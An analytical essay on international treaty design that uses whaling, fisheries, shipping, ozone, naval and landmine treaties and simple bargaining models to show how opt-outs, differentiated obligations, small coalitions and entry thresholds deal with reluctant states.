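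Two other treaties set different thresholds. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, uses tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent. Its amendment rules are in Article 16, which South Africa copied into its own law (acts.co.za, *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986*). Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten controls on chemicals it already covers by adopting "adjustments", which have no opt-out.

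| Procedure | Votes needed to adopt | Time to object | What stops the rule for everyone | Position of an objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling schedule | Three-quarters of members voting | 90 days, then at least 90 more if anyone objects | Nothing after the vote | Exempt until it withdraws its objection |
| NAFO measures | Consensus; failing that, two-thirds of parties voting yes or no | 60 days, then at least 20 more if anyone objects | Objections from a majority of parties | Exempt, but must give reasons and announce alternative measures |
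| MARPOL annexes under tacit acceptance | Two-thirds of parties present and voting | At least 10 months to stop the rule, 16 to exempt oneself | Objections from a third of parties, or from parties with half the world's merchant tonnage | Exempt, and counts as a non-party for that change |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Consensus; failing that, two-thirds, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | None | Nothing after the vote | No exemption |

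NAFO listed 13 parties in 2020. If all 13 vote, nine can adopt a catch limit. It takes seven objections to cancel the limit, so at least three of the parties that voted for it would have to object.

MARPOL's committee can also choose explicit acceptance when it adopts a change. The change then waits until two-thirds of the parties, with at least half the world's tonnage, have actively accepted it. In a treaty with 90 parties, 30 have to object to stop a change under tacit acceptance, whereas 60 have to accept it for it to pass under explicit acceptance. Governments that never reply therefore help a change pass under tacit acceptance but block it under explicit acceptance.

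Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take effect six months after official notification and bind even the states that voted against them. In 1987, industrialised countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996, without each country having to ratify the new dates.

A government that joined the protocol therefore gave up its veto over the pace of later cuts. It kept some protection, because adding new chemicals requires an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it, and a party can leave with a year's notice. Governments have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of losing a vote may have made them more flexible, but substitutes for CFCs were also getting cheaper, so it is hard to know how much the voting rule contributed.

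### What the objectors did

In 1982, the whaling commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The ban needed three-quarters of the 32 votes cast, or 24, so it passed with one vote to spare. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Peru objected, though Peru soon withdrew its objection.

The other three kept whaling. According to the International Whaling Commission's catch records, Soviet ships killed 6,056 minke whales in the first two Antarctic seasons under the ban, and Japanese ships killed 3,882. Japan took another 1,637 whales near its own coast in 1986 and 1987. So in its first years, the ban mostly bound countries that did little whaling anyway.

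But Soviet commercial whaling ended in 1987, and Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Japan then used a different exemption, which lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research. It killed 273 whales in the Antarctic in the first season and 866 in 2005/06. Japan left the convention in 2019 (NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*), so its ships now hunt commercially without an objection.

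Norway has kept its objection to the whaling ban. It killed 752 minke whales in 1986 and 1987 under that objection, paused commercial hunting, and resumed in 1993. From then until 2009 it killed 8,353, or about 490 a year. Before the ban it had killed about 2,000 a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. So Norway's catch fell by about three-quarters although the ban did not bind it. The ban may not explain much of the drop, because few Norwegians want to eat whale. The Animal Welfare Institute, which also campaigns against whaling, describes the Norwegian market as saturated.

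Iceland did not object to the 1982 ban and left the commission ten years later. In 2001, it tried to rejoin with a reservation exempting it from the ban. The members voted 19 to 0 against accepting the reservation, but 16 others refused to take part because they thought the vote illegal (International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001)). Iceland rejoined the following year with its reservation. Mexico then declared that it would not regard Iceland as a party to the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Between 2006 and about 2024, Iceland killed 1,024 fin whales and 454 minkes, according to commission figures reported by Statista. A state that misses the deadline for objecting may thus be able to leave and rejoin on better terms.

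By August 2024, Japan, Norway and Iceland had killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986 through all these routes, despite the ban (Environmental Investigation Agency (2024)). That is an average of about 1,150 a year, compared with the more than 6,000 that Japan, the Soviet Union and Norway took under their objections alone in the ban's first year.

Objections did more damage in the fisheries off Canada. Under NAFO's original rules, a party that disliked its quota could object and set its own, and governments did this regularly for badly overfished stocks in the 1980s and 1990s, according to testimony to Canadian MPs on openparliament.ca. In 1995, NAFO limited the catch of Greenland halibut to 27,000 tonnes and gave the European Union 3,400 of them. The EU objected and set its own quota of 18,630 tonnes. If the EU had caught that much and the other parties had caught their full shares, the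 total would have been about 42,000 tonnes, 56% over the limit.

Canada responded by seizing a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, in international waters. The two sides settled in April. The EU agreed to closer inspection of its boats in return for a larger share of the catch than NAFO had voted it, so it gained fish by objecting.

NAFO's members later made objecting more awkward by requiring an objector to explain whether it considers the measure discriminatory or contrary to the convention, and how it will conserve the stock instead. A panel can review the objection but can only make recommendations. One witness told Canadian MPs that an objector would probably have to defend itself publicly, which he counted as progress (openparliament.ca). Another complained that the new procedure could still let an objection run for about four years (openparliament.ca). Both may be right, because the procedure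 could deter governments that mind bad publicity without stopping others from fishing.

Opting out is less useful under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. A state has 90 days after a vote to enter a reservation, which makes it a non-party for trade in that species. But the other parties still have to apply the ban to what they buy from it, so a state that is alone in its reservation can trade only with countries outside the treaty.

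Norway, Iceland and Japan all hold reservations on whales, so they can legally trade with one another (Animal Welfare Institute). Iceland has sent most of its whale products to Japan. In 2014, a single ship took about 2,000 tonnes of Icelandic fin whale meat to Osaka. If Japan had not also opted out, Iceland's reservation would have been worth much less.

### The shipping framework

The most important recent attempt to use tacit acceptance is the Net-Zero Framework for shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that administers MARPOL, planned to limit the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel from 2028. Owners whose ships exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund for cleaner ships and poorer countries. In April 2025, governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions and the United States absent.

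Countries were supposed to adopt the framework that October. In August, the Trump administration announced that it would not accept the framework (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*). Just before the meeting, it threatened to retaliate against countries that voted in favor (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*). The threats included port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs (gCaptain, 2025).

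Opting out would have done little to protect the United States, so it had a strong reason to stop the framework altogether. Under MARPOL, a state that rejects a change counts as a non-party for that change, and parties must give the ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" in their ports (University of Oslo's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973)). An American ship calling at Rotterdam would have had to comply anyway. So would most of the ships that carry American trade, because they sail under other countries' flags.

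At the October meeting, the United States proposed explicit acceptance in place of tacit acceptance. According to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a shipowners' association, this would have made entry into force uncertain and probably much later. BIMCO also worried that some of the framework's fixed dates might pass before it became law. Many governments supported the proposal, while others insisted on the procedure that the IMO had used for 50 years. They were close to voting on it when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 to 49.

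One country's opposition does not fully explain why the framework was not adopted, because the framework may also have lacked enough support. Adoption needed two-thirds of the votes cast. If the 106 countries that voted on the delay had all voted on the framework itself, it would have needed 71 votes, but only 49 countries had opposed the delay. Some countries might have abstained, but with 49 votes in favour, 25 against would have been enough to defeat it. Several governments had changed position since April. China and India voted for the delay, and Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained (CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net-Zero Framework*).

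Supporters also feared that a narrow win would not last, because states with half the world's tonnage could still object afterwards (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*). Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, so a few small states open to American pressure could have come close to cancelling the framework on their own.

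The talks went backwards in 2026. In May, the US State Department claimed to have forced the IMO to consider alternatives without a carbon price (Pigott, *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, 2026). A working group that autumn produced no agreed text, and several delegations argued that MARPOL's air pollution rules could not include compulsory payments. When governments met in London on 30 November, they cancelled the day set aside for the postponed vote (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026).

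They instead approved an outline for further negotiation that weakens the framework, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It replaces the two levels of emission targets with a single one that would split at an unspecified later date. As a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq had suggested, it would also let owners who miss a target invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, rather than pay into the fund. The measures cannot now start before 2029, and ships would not have to comply until 2030.

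By December 2026 governments had neither adopted the framework nor formally abandoned it, and more talks were due in April 2027. According to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), most countries still supported the framework's main design, and a handful of others were to blame for the delay. The institute, which wants a strong framework, warned that governments might make it less ambitious to reach consensus.

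MARPOL does not require consensus, but after the 2025 adjournment the IMO (2025) announced that its members would keep working towards it. If members insist on consensus despite a two-thirds rule, a reluctant state regains much of the veto that the rule was meant to remove. Underdal allowed that political pressure might move a reluctant state towards an agreement, but in this case the reluctant state used pressure to move the others away from one.

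### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, also bind every state that does not reject them in time. In June 2024, the WHO's member states adopted amendments by consensus, including one that created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency". Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments.

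The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the amendments gave the WHO too much influence over American health policy. The amendments came into force for most other countries two months later. If they had needed every state's consent, one rejection would have stopped them.

The American absence does some harm, because an outbreak could start in the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, and other countries would want to hear about it quickly. But the others still get one another's reports, and each gains from its own preparations whether or not the United States takes part. The amendments also burden the United States very little if other countries follow them, so it lacked the strong reason to stop them that it had with the shipping framework.

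The Biden administration joined the consensus on the health amendments in 2024, and the Trump administration could later only reject them for the United States. But the Trump administration was already in office when the IMO met to adopt the shipping framework, so it could still influence the vote.

### Who can afford to leave the laggard behind

One complaint about opt-out procedures is that the states that most need restraining are the ones that opt out. The whaling ban at first left the main whaling fleets free to hunt, and NAFO's halibut limit did not bind the EU, which most wanted to exceed it. If such a state is pivotal, its objection has about the same effect as a veto.

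The defence of opt-outs is that the other states can at least go ahead. In the model, three keen states raised total restraint from 10 to 28 without the laggard's help. Under unanimity, the laggard can stay quiet and let the talks fail, but once a majority has adopted a rule, it must object openly and keep defending its objection. Other governments can then put pressure on it, as the United States did with Japan. The laggard can also change its mind easily, because it only has to withdraw its objection.

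The value of a majority vote with a right to opt out depends on what the laggard does after opting out. It may expand when the others hold back, as a fleet might catch the fish that others leave in the sea. If this cancels more than 40% of the other states' restraint, the three keen states in the model would do better acting alone than keeping to 9 each, though they could still gain by agreeing on a lower common level. The laggard therefore no longer sets the limit directly, but it can still lower the level the others agree on.

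Majority voting with a right to opt out therefore works best when the objector's absence does little harm, as with the health regulations, or when the objector gains little by opting out, as under CITES for a state without a trading partner. Large disadvantages to staying out help only once the rule exists. Before that, they give a powerful laggard more reason to fight the vote, and the United States fought the shipping framework much harder than Norway fought the whaling ban.

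Southern Ocean marine reserves would be a difficult case. If a majority could create one and let members opt out, China and Russia could no longer block it for everyone. But China's ships could keep catching krill inside the reserve after their competitors had left, and Norway, which also has a krill fleet, might then opt out too.

Majority voting with a right to opt out does not help when only two states are involved. If they disagree, there is no majority, and if one opts out, the rule binds only the other. The procedure could matter for the United States and China only in a larger group willing to adopt a rule over the objection of one of them.

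## Different obligations for different states

Two states cannot outvote each other, but they can accept different obligations within one agreement. One may promise more than the other, start earlier or pay part of the other's costs. The less ambitious state can still refuse, but the more ambitious one no longer has to lower its own commitments to match in order to get a deal.

### Two numbers instead of one

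Let *d*ᵢ stand for what state *i* gets in the two-state model if the talks fail. A uniform commitment needs a single level *r* that satisfies this condition for both states:

2*b*ᵢ*r* − *r*²/2 ≥ *d*ᵢ

If each state has its own level, the condition becomes:

*b*ᵢ(*r*₁ + *r*₂) − *r*ᵢ²/2 ≥ *d*ᵢ

The negotiators now have two numbers to adjust. They can still choose any uniform level that works by setting the two numbers equal, so in principle separate numbers can only add to the possible deals.

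With stakes of 3 and 1, the laggard refused every uniform level, even its own favourite of 2. It will accept 2 if the keener state does 4. Total restraint then rises from 4 to 6, and both states are better off than without a deal. The most restraint the laggard will accept now depends on what the keener state promises. It is about 2.4 if the keener state does 4, and 3 if the keener state does 5.

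A side payment of *t* from state 1 to state 2 relaxes the conditions further:

*b*₁(*r*₁ + *r*₂) − *r*₁²/2 − *t* ≥ *d*₁

*b*₂(*r*₁ + *r*₂) − *r*₂²/2 + *t* ≥ *d*₂

Adding the two lines cancels *t*, so a payment that satisfies both states exists whenever their combined payoff is at least *d*₁ + *d*₂, however unevenly the restraint affects them.

| Terms (stakes 3 and 1) | Keener state's restraint | Laggard's restraint | Keener state's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
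|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 3 | 1 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Keener state matches the laggard | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Separate numbers | 4 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Separate numbers, at the laggard's limit | 5 | 3 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Equal numbers and a payment of 5 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 5 |

Restraint of 4 by each state gives the highest combined payoff. The laggard would get nothing from this deal without a payment, so it needs at least 3.5 to sign, and the keener state would pay up to 8.5. The deal at 5 and 3 produces the same total restraint without any payment, but it raises the two states' combined costs from 16 to 17, because the keener state takes on restraint that the laggard could have provided at lower cost. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay's *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* finds more generally that, in its model of bargaining between states, cooperation without side payments almost always leaves some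 joint gains unclaimed.

Payments also make cheating more tempting. Under the deal at 4 and 2, either state would gain only 0.5 by going back to what it would do alone. Under the paid deal, the laggard would gain 4.5 by taking the money and dropping from 4 to 1. If the laggard restrained itself first and the money never came, it would be worse off than if it had never signed. Kapstein (2025), in *Side Payments in World Politics*, argues that side payments work only if they are credible, which is difficult where nobody can enforce a contract. His cautionary example is climate finance, where industrial countries have paid developing countries billions less than they promised, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs.

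The obvious remedy is to pay in instalments and let each side stop if the other does. The ozone treaty works roughly like this.

### Delays and money in the Montreal Protocol

The original 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could delay each cut by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. The other parties promised to "facilitate" access to substitutes and subsidies but did not name a sum.

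China and India did not think this was enough, and they stayed out. They used few CFCs at the time, but they had 37% of the world's population, and their possible future use made them pivotal. At 0.3 kilograms per person, the two would have used nearly 600,000 tonnes a year, when the whole world was using about a million tonnes.

Both countries sent delegations to the parties' meeting in London in June 1990. After several days of sometimes heated talks about access to Western substitutes, China said it would join. The next day, India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would recommend that India join too (Los Angeles Times, 1990). China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

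The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' costs of switching. The meeting also made the bargain explicitly conditional. Under the amended article, also published by the Ozone Secretariat, developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on technology transfer. If a developing country cannot comply because the help is inadequate, it may notify the other parties, who may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do.

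Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the protocol's success to this bargain over money and technology. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* calls the Fund "pivotal" in getting developing countries to ratify and lists China as the largest early recipient, with India second. The timing supports both accounts, though the protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members gave China and India another reason to join.

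The money was modest by the standards of international finance. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025, or just under $150 million a year. The Fund had approved $4.49 billion of spending and paid out $3.90 billion. It has supported projects in 144 countries and says it played a major part in ending their use of CFCs and several other chemicals.

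Governments renegotiate the Multilateral Fund's budget every three years, so neither side has to trust the other for long. The fund started with $160 million for 1991–93. Each of the next ten budgets was between $450 million and $573 million, and the one for 2024–26 rose to $965 million. This overstates the increase, because $429 million of it came from the previous period, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. New contributions were about $526 million.

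In November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–29, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The budget covers between two-fifths and three-fifths of that. The panel may have overestimated what countries could use in three years, since the Fund has repeatedly carried over unspent money. If it didn't, some countries may have grounds to say they cannot meet their targets.

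Developing countries have mostly met their obligations. The clearest breach came in the 2010s, when emissions of one of the main CFCs unexpectedly rose and atmospheric scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public.

### Kigali's four timetables

In Kigali in 2016, the parties extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. This time, they split the industrialised and developing countries into two groups each. OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a fact sheet from the UN Environment Programme, sets out the schedules.

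| Group | Baseline years | First obligation | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 2011–13 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 2011–13 | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–22 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–26 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% in 2047 |

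The countries in the last group are hot, and some substitutes for HFCs work less well in extreme heat. If all developing countries had needed a common timetable and the hot countries had insisted on theirs, China and more than a hundred others could have waited until 2028 to freeze their HFC use. Separate timetables limited the delay to the hot countries.

Negotiators also avoided writing a separate number for each of nearly 200 countries. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's laboratory experiment, groups that had to agree on a tailored contribution for each player often reached no agreement. The four schedules are a compromise between one number for all countries and one for each, and even these took seven years to negotiate.

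By mid-2026, 173 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft review by the Ozone Secretariat, reports that all but one of the industrialised parties met their first targets and that almost all the developing countries in the earlier group met the 2024 freeze. HFC use in developing countries peaked in 2022 and then fell, which the review calls a significant achievement because the fall came before any obligation.

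Some of this may be because countries stocked up on HFCs to raise their limits. Each country in the earlier group has a baseline equal to its average HFC use in 2020–22 plus 65% of its baseline for an older family of coolants. These countries had known since 2016 which years would count, and using more HFCs in those years earned them a higher limit. If some had stocked up, we would expect use to peak in the last baseline year, though switching early to other coolants would also lower use afterwards. The same question will arise for India and the Gulf states, whose baseline years end in 2026.

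### The Oslo protocol on sulphur

The Helsinki protocol required the same 30% cut from every party, regardless of where its sulphur fell or how much damage it did. For the Oslo protocol of 1994, negotiators started from critical loads, the amounts of pollution that soils and lakes in each area can absorb without lasting harm. They used computer models to trace sulphur from each country to where it landed, which produced different targets for different countries, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties. Germany promised to cut its emissions from 1980 levels by 83% by 2000, Spain by 35% by 2000, and Britain by 50% by 2000 and 80% by 2010.

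Britain and Spain had stayed out of Helsinki, but both ratified Oslo. So separate targets brought in two reluctant countries without lowering anyone else's target.

The targets probably did not require much. In *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, Finus and Tjøtta (2003) compared them with the cuts countries would have made without cooperating and the cuts that would have been best for all of them together, and concluded that Oslo was no "great leap forward". Their calculations depend on uncertain estimates of what pollution damage is worth. But Aakvik and Tjøtta, using recorded emissions, also found no significant effect of Oslo, though Isaksen thinks their method can hide one.

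Setting different obligations for each state can make it easier to sign a treaty that changes nothing. In the model with stakes of 3 and 1, a treaty that set targets of 3 for the keener state and 1 for the less keen one would satisfy both, but each would only be promising what it already intended to do.

The Oslo Protocol also had no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund. A country whose sulphur fell mostly on its neighbours had little reason of its own to cut deeply, and the neighbours were not paying it to. The ecological calculations therefore plausibly shaped the targets mainly where they agreed with what governments were already willing to do.

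### Battleships in a fixed ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer precedent for rivals. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers that each major naval power could keep. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy could each have 175,000.

Japan asked for 70% of the American tonnage, which its naval planners thought sufficient to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. It settled for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their bases in the western Pacific, a side payment in security rather than money. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Washington knew that Tokyo would accept 60% if pressed, and held out for that figure.

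The powers largely kept their promises on battleships. They scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and built almost no new ones until the treaty expired at the end of 1936. They competed in cruisers instead, since the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. Several Japanese cruisers exceeded the size limit. The 1930 London treaty capped cruisers too. Japan got close to 70% overall, but only about 60% in the heaviest class.

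Many Japanese naval officers regarded the ratios as an insult and a danger. After the London treaty, they accused the government of overriding the navy, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, who died the following year. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and when they refused, it walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936.

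Ratios were only part of the reason. By then, Japan had also occupied Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Some Japanese leaders in 1922 had thought 60% was a good deal, because the American economy was so much larger that an unrestricted race would leave Japan further behind. They were right about the race. In 1940, Congress ordered a fleet expansion that Japan could not match.

Rivalry of this kind also changes the earlier calculations. Suppose each state counts some fraction *w* of its rival's gain as its own loss. Under the deal at 4 and 2, the keener state gains 2.5 and the laggard 0.5, so the laggard refuses if *w* is more than one-fifth. A deal at 5 and 2 divides the gains more evenly, with 1 for the keener state and 1.5 for the laggard, and both accept it if *w* is below two-thirds. Negotiators can rebalance a deal between rivals by setting a separate number for each state, but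 if each state counts the other's whole gain as its own loss, no deal can leave both better off.

A deal at the laggard's limit is also fragile. At 5 and 3, the laggard gets exactly what it would get without the deal, so even a small rise in its costs or resentment gives it reason to leave. The treaty might have lasted longer if the Americans had conceded 70%, although the extra 10 percentage points might only have delayed the demand for equality.

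The Kigali Amendment's unequal terms eventually converge, because all four groups of countries finish with cuts of 80% or 85%. The Washington Naval Treaty's ratio gave Japan no way to reach equality, however much it grew. A fixed ratio between American and Chinese AI capacity would have the same defect unless the two governments agreed when to revise it.

### The 2014 US–China climate announcement

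On 12 November 2014 in Beijing, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced different climate goals side by side. The United States intended to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. None of these goals was legally binding, and neither government made its goals conditional on the other's.

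The United States missed its goal, with emissions by 2025 only about a fifth below the 2005 level. President Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement in his first term, President Biden rejoined it, and Trump withdrew again in his second term.

China is doing better on its own goal, which was easier in some respects. Non-fossil sources supplied nearly 20% of its energy in 2024, six years early. Its emissions were roughly a fifth higher in 2024 than in 2014, as the announcement allowed. They seem to have levelled off since, though it is too early to be sure they have peaked.

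If the two governments had made matching pledges, the American failure would have released China from its promise. China carried on, probably because its goal served its interests in energy security and in selling solar panels and batteries. That also makes it hard to say how much the announcement changed, since some analysts had expected Chinese emissions to peak around 2030 before Xi promised it.

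The two goals are hard to compare because one is a percentage cut and the other is a date. Mitch McConnell, who was about to become Senate majority leader, complained that the deal required China to do nothing for 16 years. The White House replied in effect that China would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new non-fossil power by 2030, close to the entire American generating capacity at the time. Both descriptions were defensible, although McConnell's left out the energy goal. A critic in either country can nearly always find a measure by which the other side has to do less.

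Vague comparisons also have an advantage. Nobody could reduce the 2014 goals to a ratio like 5:3, so neither government had to accept a public ranking or settle who had conceded more. The Washington treaty was much easier to check, but it also made Japan's lower rank obvious.

Disputes over fairness tend to continue after countries sign a treaty, especially over which countries belong in the group with easier obligations. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates count as developing countries under the Montreal Protocol, although they are among the richest countries per person. China has kept that status since joining, while becoming the largest emitter of greenhouse gases. Developing countries, for their part, object that developed countries' obligations are being weakened. Business Standard's *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks* reports that India, speaking for a group that included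 China and Saudi Arabia at the UN climate conference in November 2026, complained about the "dilution of the historical responsibility and obligations of developed country parties". The group accepted the conference's decision anyway.

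## Small groups, entry thresholds and pressure on outsiders

Separate obligations make a deal easier for a reluctant state to accept, but the other states still need its signature. They can try to remove that need by starting without the reluctant state or by choosing an entry threshold that it cannot block. An entry threshold is a clause that brings a treaty into force only when a set number or kind of states has joined. Governments can also penalise a state for staying out, so that it prefers to join.

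### Starting with a smaller group

Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, shared Underdal's pessimism about cases where every state must consent to serious commitments. He proposed main climate agreements with fewer countries that included the most important ones.

Having fewer participants helps because each extra one is another chance of including a very reluctant state. Suppose the strictest level each state will accept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. In a group of *n* states, the lowest of these limits averages 10/(*n* + 1), which is about 0.05 for 190 states, 0.9 for ten and 3.3 for two.

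Victor chose members by their importance, so his group includes important states that are reluctant, and their reluctance still limits what the group can agree to. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that an institution that admits the keenest states first and the others later tends to end up with deeper cooperation than one that admits them all at once.

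Suppose cooperation runs from 0 to 10, five states' preferred levels are 9, 8, 7, 5 and 2, and each state favours whichever option is closer to its preferred level. If all five must agree at the start, the state that prefers 2 will accept nothing above 4. If the three keenest states start alone, they can settle on 8. The state that prefers 5 will then join, because 8 is closer to 5 than the 0 it would get outside the group. Once in, it would like to lower the level, but the founders can block that. The state that prefers 2 stays out, so four states cooperate at 8 instead of five at 4 or less.

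The European Community grew in roughly this way. Six countries founded it and wrote its farm policy, and Britain had to accept that policy when it joined in 1973. The trap Scharpf described also protects the founders' level of cooperation from later, less willing members.

The example assumes that a state gets nothing by staying out. This is fair for a common market, which can keep outsiders' goods out, but not for the climate or a fish stock, where outsiders benefit from the members' restraint. In the earlier case of three states with stakes of 3 and a newcomer with a stake of 2, the newcomer gets 56 if it stays out while they do 9 each, but 31.5 if it joins at that level, so it has no reason to join, however long the others wait.

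Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, describes a "small coalition paradox". Two countries gain by setting a common carbon price, and either would lose by dropping out. As more countries join, the best common price rises further above what each would choose alone, so leaving becomes more tempting. If ten identical countries are free to form groups, they end up in five pairs. The average carbon price is then double what they would choose separately, but only a fifth of the efficient level. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 announcement by the United States and China might be an example of such a pairing.

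The record of trade agreements is mixed. Victor presents the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as a model for climate policy because it began in the 1940s with simple bargains that suited its members and deepened them over successive rounds. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* tests how much GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), increased trade between their members. It finds that both had their largest effect when they had the fewest members, and that the effect shrank as others joined until it was no longer statistically significant. Admitting states one after another evidently does not guarantee that an institution keeps its depth. However, GATT might have been shallower still if everyone had joined at the start, which cannot be tested.

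### The Mine Ban Treaty

Willing states can also leave a forum in which reluctant ones hold a veto. In 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, agreed to restrict antipersonnel landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately and sign it by the end of 1997. At the final talks in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The other participants refused, and 122 governments signed the treaty in December 1997 without the United States.

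The treaty banning antipersonnel mines now has 162 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Ninety-four countries have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines, and 32 have cleared all their known mined land. The 35 states still outside the treaty include the United States, China, Russia and India, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* ("Threats to the treaty banning antipersonnel mines"). A forum that required consensus would therefore hardly have produced a total ban.

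A mine ban was worth having without those states because much of its benefit is local. A country that clears its fields protects its farmers, whatever Russia does. But a country that expects an invasion must also consider what it gives up by not having mines.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention at the end of 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. No state had left before. All five border Russia. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* quotes the Polish parliamentarian Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, who argued that Ukraine had slowed the Russian advance with almost three million mines. She said that if war came, there would be mines on Polish soil anyway, and the only question was whether they would all be Russian. Poland's withdrawal took six months, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country would then be able to mine its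 eastern border within 48 hours, according to the Russian news site Mail.ru.

Russia was already outside the treaty when Finland and Poland joined in 2012, so its absence alone did not make them leave. They left because they came to see Russia as a greater danger. A small group can therefore do without a reluctant state for years and still lose members when that state becomes a threat. The members it loses will be those facing the threat, whose membership matters most.

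Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, and it has since made and used new mines. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign for the ban, considers the suspension unlawful. Under the treaty, a state that gives notice of withdrawal while at war cannot leave until the war ends.

Lebanon, by contrast, joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, although it had cited its security situation as a reason not to join since the early 2000s (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Its neighbours Israel and Syria remain outside the treaty. Lebanon has at least 15.8 square kilometres of mined land to clear and has never produced or exported the banned mines, so it probably had more to gain from the ban than Poland did, and less to give up. Its choice suggests that a treaty's benefits can outweigh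 the risk of having a hostile neighbour outside it.

### Choosing an entry threshold

States that leave a forum to negotiate a treaty elsewhere have to decide how many ratifications it needs to take effect. The Mine Ban Treaty needed ratification by any 40 states, so no single state could block it. The nuclear test-ban treaty needs ratification by all 44 states it names, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect.

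In the earlier example, three keen states have stakes of 3 and a laggard has a stake of 1. The keen states gain if all three bind themselves to 9 each. But if only two did so, they would gain nothing, and if only one did so while the others carried on as before, its payoff would fall from 25.5 to 7.5. An entry threshold of three ratifications ensures that no keen state is bound alone.

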